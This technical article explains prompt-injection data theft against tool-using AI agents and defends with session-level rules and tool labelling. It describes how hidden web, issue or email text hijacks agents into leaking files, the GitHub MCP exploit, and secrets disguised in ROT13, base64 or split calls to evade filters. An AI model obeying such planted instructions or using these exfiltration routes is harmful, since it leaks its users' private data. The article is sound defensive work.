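# How separately valid tool calls combine into an attack, and what session-level rules can stop

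## Background: agents, sessions and the three ingredients of data theft

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, using the result of each call to choose the next. The tools might fetch a web page, open a private file or send an email. Each of those calls can be well formed and permitted, yet together they can send the file to an attacker who wrote the web page. To prevent this, engineers can check each call on its own or write a session rule, which is code outside the model that decides whether to allow a call based on the calls before it. A typical session rule blocks email once the agent has read something a stranger could have written. Such rules prevent some thefts but also interfere with legitimate work.

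### How an agent works

Suppose an office assistant has five tools. `fetch_page` retrieves a web page, `read_inbox` returns the user's recent email, `read_file` opens a company document, `send_email` sends a message, and `delete_file` deletes a document. The user asks the assistant to send the company's contract terms to a supplier.

The model's first reply is a request to run `read_file` on the terms document. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. The model outputs a structured request, the developer's program executes it, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here, the program opens the file, adds its text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then outputs a second request, to run `send_email` with the supplier's address as the recipient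 and the terms in the body. The program sends the email and reports success. The model's next reply is a closing line to the user with no further request, so the loop ends. We refer to this run as log A.

Each request in log A is a tool call, which consists of a tool name and a set of arguments. The developer supplies a schema for every tool, listing the arguments it accepts and the form each must take. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools from many makers, every tool likewise has a unique name and a schema, and the model decides when to call it (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

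Before running a call, the program can check the arguments against the schema. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires servers that offer tools to validate all inputs, and gives a wrongly formatted date and an out-of-range value as examples of validation errors. Such errors go back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Schema validation is useful for catching malformed calls, such as a `send_email` call with no recipient. But it accepts a call that sends the wrong document to a valid address, because the schema describes only the form of an email and does not record who originated the request.

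The model's only input is its context window, the text it can process at once. A session is the series of tool calls and results that share one context window. Some data, such as files the agent has written or notes in a memory store, remains after the session ends, but the session's text does not carry over automatically.

Whether a developer's program can block a tool call depends on where the call runs. If the developer runs the tool, the program receives the request before the tool runs and can refuse it. Anthropic runs a few other tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and those calls usually finish before the developer's program is notified.

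### One channel for instructions and data

In log B, from another day, the same user asks only for a summary of the supplier's web page. The assistant calls `fetch_page`. The page contains instructions, which a human visitor would not notice, for AI assistants to email out the contract terms. The model follows them, calling `read_file` on the terms document and then making the same `send_email` call as in log A, with the same recipient and body.

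| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Send the contract terms to the supplier | Summarise the supplier's page |
| First call | `read_file` (contract terms) | `fetch_page` (supplier's page, with hidden text) |
| Second call | `send_email` (terms, to the supplier) | `read_file` (contract terms) |
| Third call | none | `send_email` (terms, to the supplier) |

In log A, someone with the authority to disclose the terms decided to disclose them, while in log B nobody at the company made that decision. The attacker only needs to edit the page and read the supplier's mailbox, so they could be a dishonest salesperson at the supplier or an intruder in its systems.

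Log B is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Untrusted content means any text or image reaching the model that an outsider could have created. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use the term for jailbreaking, where someone directly tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection is the model vendor's problem.

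Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the user's request and the web pages it reads through the same input. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections from a model's internal signals, explains that user instructions, web pages, emails and tool outputs all become a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and that the same layers of the network process them all. Nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no notion of "data" or "instructions" and only ever predicts the next token.

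Older technologies had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases got parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent so far, and David C thinks they may never get one. In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and he advises assuming that it will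 be confused and limiting the damage.

Many measures make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, label it or add warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these good practice but not a hard security boundary. Model makers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions over any it finds in a document, which the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds reduces injection without eliminating it. Classifiers can scan incoming content, but they do badly when an injection does not look like one. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 8,400 emails in which the suspect and neutral versions shared the same professional text and differed only in one clause that asserted authority. The classifier scored 0.59 on a scale where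 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is hard by design because such clauses are common in office email, but attackers can write emails like these too.

How often attacks succeed against today's models depends a great deal on who is attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted in public competitions. Against this model, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the success rate was 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

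Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker, a program trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it later attacked. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With extra probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, it succeeded in only 12.80% of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

Some of these results reflect less badly on the model than they seem to. Anthropic treats the setting as a stress test, since a real attacker rarely gets 200 tries at a known target. Every success also came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which the product diverts requests that its safety classifiers flag. The same attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, and in that test the newer model itself failed. Someone securing an office assistant cannot choose the attacker, so neither test's success rate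 is a good basis for a guarantee. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that if the separation of instructions from data is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser against it until an attack works.

### The lethal trifecta

If injection will sometimes succeed, the next thing to ask is what a successful one can do. For data theft, Willison gave a short answer in June 2025. An agent is open to it when it combines what he named the lethal trifecta:

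- access to private data, which many tools exist to provide;
- exposure to untrusted content, by any mechanism that lets text or images under an attacker's control reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off.

The last ingredient includes more than email. Any tool that can make a web request also qualifies, even if it only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data. A link that the user later clicks can also carry the data out. An outbound call is any call that can carry data to someone outside, whatever the tool's name.

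Log B uses all three ingredients in order. `fetch_page` brings in the attacker's text, `read_file` brings in the secret, and `send_email` sends the secret out. The theft fails if any one is missing. Without access to private data, the injected text can still make the assistant send a message, but the message can't contain anything confidential. Without untrusted content, nobody outside the company can start the chain, though this assumes that the company's own files contain no text from outsiders, which is a large assumption in an office. Without outbound calls, the hijacked assistant can open the contract terms but can't send them to anyone.

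One tool can supply two of the three ingredients, so counting tools is a poor way to spot the combination. For example, `read_inbox` gives an agent access to private correspondence and also exposes it to text from anyone who knows the address. An assistant with only `read_inbox` and `send_email` therefore has all three. Anthropic gives nearly the same example, in which a user asks for a summary of the inbox and the agent reads an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim.

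The trifecta covers only data theft. It misses attacks such as an injected instruction to run `delete_file`, which does damage without an outbound channel. Meta's later Agents Rule of Two narrows this gap by counting tools that change things as well as tools that communicate.

Willison lists more than a dozen products where researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by mid-2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, Google Bard and ChatGPT. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the outbound channel. The model still followed planted instructions but could no longer send the data out. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that the outbound channel is generally the easiest ingredient to remove, because restricting it reduces the agent's usefulness the least. Access to private data is often the reason for having the agent, and hostile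 text can reach it by too many routes to block them all.

In 2026 vendors were still trying to prevent data theft by restricting outbound channels. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June, limits outbound network requests but does not try to keep injections out of what the model reads. Anthropic's page-fetching tool for Claude refuses web addresses that the model has composed itself, which blocks the simplest way of sending data out. Although Anthropic controls the whole product, it missed another outbound channel, because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a site whose links each stood for a letter, so that the agent spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

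Users who assemble an agent from separate parts are worse off, and Willison thinks vendors can do nothing for them. MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Occasionally a single package has all three ingredients, as GitHub's official MCP server did, but most of the MCP attacks Willison has followed depend on a user combining several packages. Suppose the office assistant gets its browser from one maker, its file access from another and its email from a third. The email tool's maker has no reason to forbid sending email, and the browser's maker cannot know that the assistant also has a file reader. Each tool can be sound on its own, and only the person who connected them can see that log B is possible.

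## Why checks on single calls miss the attack

A per-call check receives the current call with no record of what came before. The office assistant might have four such checks: schema validation, a permission check, a content filter or model judge that reads the arguments, and a prompt asking the user to approve the call. In Log B, a doctored web page gets the assistant to email the contract terms to the supplier, and each call can pass all four checks.

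### Log B and four per-call checks

Log B passes schema validation because `fetch_page` has a valid web address, `read_file` has the path of a real document, and `send_email` has a recipient and a body. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private data through tool arguments, distinguishes syntactic validity from semantic authorization. A call is syntactically valid if it fits the tool's schema. It is semantically authorized if the task, its purpose and the destination permit both the operation and the information in it. A schema can establish only syntactic validity. Telling the model what it may disclose does not reliably prevent unauthorized calls, since agents in the study's synthetic tests violated an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions.

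The permission check determines whether this agent, acting for this user, may use this tool. A stricter version also checks the arguments, though developers often have to add that themselves. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use but didn't check argument values by default. Even the stricter version wouldn't stop log B, because the user is allowed to read the contract terms and write to the supplier, and log A needs both permissions.

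In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "permission laundering". In their example, an agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each call, but the salaries are for internal use only. They ran 56 attack tasks on five models with no defence in place. Attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five, and in 68% on the older Claude Sonnet 4.

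A content filter or model judge checks the arguments of a call. In log B, those arguments are a business email from a company to its supplier, with contract terms in the body. The email contains no malware or abuse, and companies send emails like it every day. To flag it, the judge would also need the user's request, which was only to summarize a web page. Developers can supply that context, but then the check is no longer per-call.

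A guard that sees the earlier steps can still fail to connect them. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) receives the conversation so far along with each proposed call. Of the unsafe calls it missed in the paper's error analysis, 17.5% involved risk that built up over several steps, and another 16.4% involved prompt injections that depended on context. These shares don't measure how often the guard fails. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains its guard on complete runs instead of single actions, because an action's safety can depend on which files the agent opened earlier.

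The last check is the user's approval. The approval prompt shows an email to a supplier the user knows, containing terms that the company does send to suppliers, and the prompt would look exactly the same in log A. An attentive user might remember asking only for a summary and refuse, but that depends on their memory, because the prompt doesn't show what happened earlier in the session. A colleague who approves calls on the user's behalf has no memory of the session, and many people stop reading approval prompts anyway.

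### Identical calls get identical verdicts

Log B gets past these checks because they take one call at a time, and it ends in the same call as log A. A per-call check is a function *f* that takes a call and returns "allow" or "block". If *s* is the call that emails the terms to the supplier, the check returns *f*(*s*) for both logs, so it must allow both emails or block both. A larger model or a better-trained classifier would still compute *f*(*s*) from the same input. A check that answers at random would block the two emails with equal probability.

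The `read_file` call in log B is the same as the first call in log A. The `fetch_page` call also occurs in log C, a harmless run where the user asks for a summary of the same page before the attacker has edited it. Every call in log B therefore appears in log A or log C, so a per-call check that lets those two finish must also let log B finish.

In practice, two emails would rarely match word for word, and a judge might notice an odd phrase in the stolen one. But the attacker influences the wording and can try to make it ordinary. A scanner that reads the web page gets different inputs in logs B and C, but that is injection detection, which depends on recognising the attack.

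Per-call checks still work when the attack needs a call that no legitimate session contains, but they fail when the harmful call is also part of someone's normal work. If the assistant never needs to send contract terms to anyone, for example, the developer can block *s* everywhere without disrupting legitimate work. A per-call check can also block an email to an address the company has never used.

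### One remembered fact

To tell the two logs apart, the program has to remember something. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. The paper described such policies as automata. An automaton has a set of states and moves between them as steps arrive. It rejects any step for which its current state has no transition.

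His first example is the policy "No Send after FileRead", which someone might use to keep downloaded code from leaking files. It needs two states:

| Current state | `FileRead` | `Send` | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read (start) | Allow; move to "file read" | Allow; stay | Allow; stay |
| File read | Allow; stay | No transition, so stop the program | Allow; stay |

Suppose one program sends a message as its first step, and another reads a file and then sends the same message. The automaton's second state adds one bit of memory, which lets it allow the first program's message and stop the second program before it sends. No per-call check can do that, because the `Send` step is the same in both programs. A per-call check is an automaton with only one state, which either has a transition for `Send` or doesn't, so it allows both messages or blocks both.

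Schneider's policy would suit the office assistant poorly. The agent also reads a file before sending in log A, so the automaton would stop both logs. Only in log B has the agent read something an outsider could have written. If `fetch_page` replaces `FileRead` in the table, log A reaches `send_email` in the start state and the email goes out, while log B reaches it in the second state and the program blocks it. A session flag is a recorded fact, such as "untrusted content has been read", that nothing clears during the session. The new rule doesn't detect injections, so if the user of log C, whose page was clean, then asked the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, the rule would block that email too.

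The monitor needs enough control over the program to stop it before the forbidden step. This rules out tools that a vendor runs on its own servers. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's state. For an agent, that means keeping the flag in ordinary code outside the model, where injected text can't change it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise recommends recording authorization as durable state outside the prompt instead of inferring it from the transcript. Schneider notes that the monitor could notify the program instead of ending the whole run. The program could then try another step, much as an agent can continue after an error message.

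The hardest part may be deciding what counts as `Send`. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the policy has to cover them all. For the office assistant, a rule that lists only `send_email` would miss `fetch_page`, whose web requests can also carry data. Even with a complete list, monitors of this kind can't enforce an information-flow policy exactly, so they have to enforce a stricter one.

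### Searching the arguments for the secret

Searching outgoing calls for the secret wouldn't help the program separate log A from log B, since the contract terms are in both emails. Such a search is more promising for something that should never go to an outsider, such as a password or an access token. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this easier case in *The Framing Gap*.

In the experiment, the agent had a made-up secret, a policy that allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted host, and the task of summarising a web page. The tools were dummies that recorded their arguments and sent nothing. The agent made a single decision, either to post data to an address or to finish with a reply. Each trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the secret on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one.

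GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten openly worded kinds of attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded one of them so that the secret looked like a routine part of the request, such as a configuration value. The reworded attack was meant to send the same data off the machine, but with the two most effective versions GPT-4o leaked the secret every time. Success rates for five paraphrases of one of those versions ranged from 0% to 100%, and an attacker who tried three of them would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Rewording made five of the six models much easier to attack.

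Rahman and Kim next added a filter that blocked any call containing the secret unless it was going to the trusted host. This filter can't fail against plain text, because it blocks exactly what they defined as a leak. They therefore used the page to request the secret in disguised form. They also built a second filter that undid the disguises they had anticipated, then searched for the secret. The table gives the share of trials in which GPT-4o leaked the secret, for five of the nine forms they tried.

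| Form of the secret in the call | No filter | Filter for the exact secret | Filter that also decodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second filter missed ROT13 because it had no decoder for it. The developer could add one, but the attacker could then switch to another encoding. A better model may make this worse, because it can produce more encodings correctly. GPT-4o correctly produced five of the six encodings that Rahman and Kim asked it for directly.

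An attacker can also split the secret across several calls, which the experiment did not test, or move it through a file. In an example from *G-CARB* (2026), an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. If the agent attaches the note by file name, the email call's arguments contain nothing from the certificate for a filter to find.

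One per-call check that did work was an allow-list of destinations. It blocks every post to an unlisted host, whatever the content, so it stops all of these attacks, but it also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted hosts. If an assistant only ever writes to a few known addresses, this is a strong defence that gets in the way of little legitimate work, and the developer should use it. It does not stop the attack in log B, because the supplier's address has to be on the list for log A to work.

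Rahman and Kim also had a small model read the incoming page, with a prompt describing the behaviour to look for. It flagged all 80 pages it saw from the reworded family and none of the clean ones. They treat this as an upper bound, since they had tailored the prompt to the attack. Still, the page contained plain evidence of an attack that was missing from the outgoing call.

The leak rates are dated. GPT-4o is an old model and the other five are small. The ChatGPT product resisted the same kind of page in all 48 valid trials, but the experiment could not show why. Newer models vary widely. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulated environments, indirect attacks succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Opus 4.6. The filters' weakness doesn't depend on these rates, because it only matters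 once a model has followed the page.

### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a data theft in which even the destination belonged to the victim. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. Anyone can also read a public repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to its contents.

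Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker files an issue with hidden instructions on the user's public repository. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's issue, follows its instructions to read the user's private repositories, and puts what it found in a pull request on the public repository. In the demonstration, the pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

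The server did all of this with one valid access token. The agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

| Step | Why the token permits it |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | Anyone may read them |
| Read the private repositories | The token belongs to their owner |
| Open a pull request on the public repository | The owner may propose changes to their own project |

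The other checks would miss this attack too. The calls were well formed, so a format check would pass them. A destination allow-list would have to include GitHub, or the agent couldn't do its job. A filter on the pull request would find a few personal facts about the project's author, but people often publish such facts on purpose, so the filter would have little reason to block them. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow". The model, Claude 4 Opus, was very recent at the time and still followed the attacker's instructions.

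The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. A token limited to the Pacman project would have prevented the theft, but it would also have kept the agent out of the private projects in every other session. The user again has to allow both the legitimate access and the theft or block both, and has to choose in advance for the whole account.

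The company also published a rule that avoids this choice by comparing the repository named in each call with those named in earlier calls and allowing only one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issues, so the secret would never have entered the session. The user could still work on a private project in a new session, but could not do work that needs two repositories at once, even when both are private and no stranger has written in either.

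### Whether the model notices the chain

Unlike per-call checks, the model has the whole session in its context window, so it might detect when harmless calls add up to a harmful result. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building chains of two to six calls in which every call but the last is benign.

In one example, the user asks the agent to compress an important patent document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive has everything. Finally, the user says disk space is low and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files. People often delete old archives, but here doing so destroys the only copy of the document.

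An automated system planned each chain, ran it in a simulated environment to check that it worked, and wrote innocent-sounding requests to go with it. The early steps went into the conversation as if they had already happened. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the last step. Over 483 cases, seven of the eight models tested took the last step more than 90% of the time. Magistral Small took it 77.8% of the time, and when it didn't complete the step, the reason seems to have been mostly lack of skill, as it rarely refused.

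The best defence was a prompt telling the agent to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each call. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first turn, but the rate was back up to 86.7% by the third.

These numbers are limited evidence about log B. The attacker in STAC is the user, who gives the agent orders directly, whereas in log B an outsider has to get instructions to the agent through a web page. Chaining also explains only part of the success. On 390 of the cases, a single prompt with the same final goal and no preparation worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, are also old.

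In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models with a more adaptive attacker. Chains succeeded 94.6% of the time against GPT-5.1, 95.9% against Gemini 3 Flash and 73.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered these rates to between 58% and 76%, and a classifier that screens prompts lowered them to just under 50%. The benchmark also includes attacks that plant a task in the content an agent reads, which are much closer to log B. Those succeeded 21.5% of the time against GPT-5.1 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apparently, a model can be good at ignoring instructions planted by third parties and still fail to detect an attack spread across its user's requests.

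Later results are mixed. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents built on Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Without protection, the agents carried out 72.9% to 84.5% of the attack chains. Five scanners that audit tools one at a time before installation detected none of the attacks.

In tests at Meta for *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates when they ran STAC's method against four recent models. The method produced harm in 6.0% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8, 9.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12.4% for GLM-5.2 and 14.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models probably account for some of the drop from above 90%, but the test was also harder for the attacker because the agent had to carry out the whole chain itself in a simulation of 30 services. The 2025 test had replayed the early steps for it.

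Jung and colleagues also built their own attack generator, which maps how the effect of one tool can make another tool usable, then searches the map for harmful paths. It raised the rates to 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. The user's request in these scenarios is always innocent. In their opening example, a user asks the agent to email the week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, lists the files on the drive, exports the report and sends it. The agent has permission for each of these five calls, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

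## Labelling each tool by what it reads and where it can send

Before a program can enforce a rule like "no email after untrusted content", someone has to tell it which tools bring in untrusted content and which can send data out. The developer can do this by answering three questions about every tool:

- Does it return private data?
- Could an outsider have written any of what it returns?
- Can a call carry data out?

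The program then uses these answers to label the data each tool returns. If the answers for `read_inbox` are yes for both private data and outsiders' text, everything it returns counts as private and untrusted.

### The office assistant's inventory

| Tool | Returns private data? | Could an outsider have written the result? | Can a call carry data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | No, if it reaches only the public web | Yes | Yes, in the web address |
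| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes, anyone can email the user | No |
| `read_file` | Yes | Yes, some documents came from outside | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `delete_file` | No | No | No |

The company wrote most of its documents, but staff also save suppliers' quotes and job applicants' CVs in the same folders. Even one such document means `read_file` gets a yes in the outsider column. `delete_file` gets three noes because the columns cover only theft. A developer who also wants to prevent damage needs a fourth column for tools that change things.

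A theft requires both untrusted text and private data to be in the session before an outbound call, in either order. If the user has already had the assistant read the contract terms, a page it fetches afterwards only has to make the assistant send them. To list the possible thefts, the developer takes every combination of one tool with a yes from each column, and the same tool can fill more than one place. The office assistant has three sources of untrusted text, two sources of private data and two outbound tools, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 chains. In the table, "send" stands for either `send_email` or `fetch_page`.

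| Untrusted text comes from | Private data from `read_file` | Private data from `read_inbox` |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | `fetch_page`, `read_file`, send | `fetch_page`, `read_inbox`, send |
| `read_inbox` | `read_inbox`, `read_file`, send | `read_inbox`, send |
| `read_file` | `read_file`, send | `read_file`, `read_inbox`, send |

Log B is the top left chain, which ends in `send_email`. Four of the twelve chains need only two calls. Removing `send_email` leaves six chains, because `fetch_page` can still send the data out, while removing `fetch_page` instead leaves four.

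### Tools that are hard to label

Some tools do different things depending on their arguments. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an MCP tool that runs any command on the user's computer. One command downloads a web page, another prints a file of access keys, and a third uploads that file. The tool needs a yes in every column, even if the developer installed it only to run tests. Microsoft's rule of thumb for such cases is to assume that a prompt injection can make the agent do anything its user could.

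Labelling a tool for its worst case is too strict for some calls. For example, `send_email` counts as outbound even when the recipient is a colleague. The developer can split it into one tool that accepts only company addresses and another that accepts any address. Alternatively, the program can label each call based on its arguments. It can do the same for `read_file`, treating folders as trusted if only staff can write to them.

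But the owner of a folder or project may not have written everything in it. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issue descriptions, merge request descriptions and code comments as places where hostile instructions can reach an agent, and all of these can be in a company's own project.

Developers are also likely to mislabel tools that only read. `fetch_page` changes nothing, so they may class it as harmless and forget that its requests also send data out. A search tool that always queries the same trusted service is less risky, because an attacker would need access to that service's records to read that data.

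### Link previews and the Silent Egress experiment

Some text reaches the model without a tool call. Many assistants automatically fetch the links a user mentions and add each page's title, description and text to the conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured what an attacker can do with these link previews.

Lan and colleagues ran an agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and always asked it to summarise a page. They had placed secrets, such as an access key, directly in its context, and the page contained instructions to send them to the attacker's server. They varied where the instructions appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the data in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

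In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent contacted the attacker's server. It never did in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the attack.

Splitting the data made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when it was meant to send everything at once. The first request contained a recognisable part of the secret in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%, though some of that drop may come from botched requests. The paper also reports a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its definition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

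Lan and colleagues then tested each defence in 30 runs on pages that had the instructions in the body. Putting tags around the page's text and telling the model never to treat it as instructions had no effect, and the agent contacted the attacker every time. Adding a strict security policy to the system prompt instead reduced this to two-thirds of runs. When the program enforced a list of permitted domains, it blocked every request to the attacker, although the model attempted one in all 30 runs. The tags were a kind of label, but they relied on the model to act on them.

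The set-up favoured the attacker, with one small model, a minimal system prompt and secrets in plain view, so 88.1% is a poor guide to how a current commercial agent would perform. The attack's route is more informative, because the untrusted text came from the preview and the secret from the context, and a list of tools would include neither. The inventory therefore needs rows for everything that enters the context, including previews, the system prompt and the files a user attaches. If the program also previews links that the model writes, the preview should be marked as able to carry data out.

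### Who supplies the labels

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's maker supply some of this information as optional annotations. Its schema for the July 2026 revision, *v2026_07_28*, defines four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
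| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

These hints are a poor way to answer the three questions. None of them covers private data, so `read_file` and a tool that tells the time could have the same hints. `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish bringing text in from sending data out. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), also describes a typical use of the read-only hint: a client, the program that connects the agent to its tools, might skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server. The hint would be accurate for `fetch_page`, so if its server were trusted, the client might allow an outbound call without asking the user.

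A server can also give false hints, such as declaring a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During review of the original proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

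Better hints may come from a working group on annotations, which is reviewing six independent proposals. The group is also considering whether to label individual tool responses, which would suit tools whose results are only sometimes private or untrusted. However, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new hints for the July revision. That revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so the program running the agent has to keep the session flag.

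For now, the deployer (whoever sets up the agent for its users) has to supply most of the answers. The deployer knows which folders hold salaries and whether suppliers can upload to them, which the tool's maker can't know. Labelling takes little time per tool. Zhao and colleagues had a language model draft similar labels for 12,230 tools and then had people check them, which took 71 hours, or about 21 seconds per tool. The model found 98.0% of the labels that the reviewers settled on, and 85.5% of the labels it proposed were correct. Its mistakes were therefore mostly unnecessary labels, which are safer than missing ones.

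A scanner can also look for dangerous combinations of tools. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, released a preview of toxic flow analysis. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the method builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might call its tools, recording how trusted each tool is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. The method then finds and scores the sequences that would cause a leak. The scanner warns of a data leak only when it finds an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool, which closely match the three questions.

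Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools. Five tools have 32 combinations and fifty have about 10<sup>15</sup>. A much faster test is enough for data theft, because a chain exists whenever every column of the inventory has at least one yes. Listing the chains still helps in deciding which tool to remove or restrict.

The scanner's current version, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, so its results depend heavily on what each tool's maker wrote. To collect the descriptions, it has to start the local servers, which may run unchecked code. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm they can do.

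### Tools with missing or outdated labels

If someone adds a `get_time` tool to the office assistant without labelling it, the program can treat the tool as worst-case or harmless, or withhold it until someone has answered the three questions.

Assuming the worst about a tool means answering yes to all three questions about it. The number of chains then rises from 12 to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, and asking for the time makes the program block email for the rest of the session. This is safe, but people who keep hitting pointless blocks may turn the rule off. MCP's defaults are similarly pessimistic, but many servers come without hints and, according to Model Context Protocol, clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

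Treating a new tool as harmless causes no errors, so nobody notices when the assumption is wrong. If the new tool were `read_reviews`, customers could put instructions to the agent in their reviews, and the program would never set the session flag.

Withholding the tool is usually the best choice if someone is responsible for the agent's tools. That person answers the questions once, and a missing answer is easy to notice because the tool doesn't work. If users add tools themselves and nobody reviews them, it is better to assume the worst.

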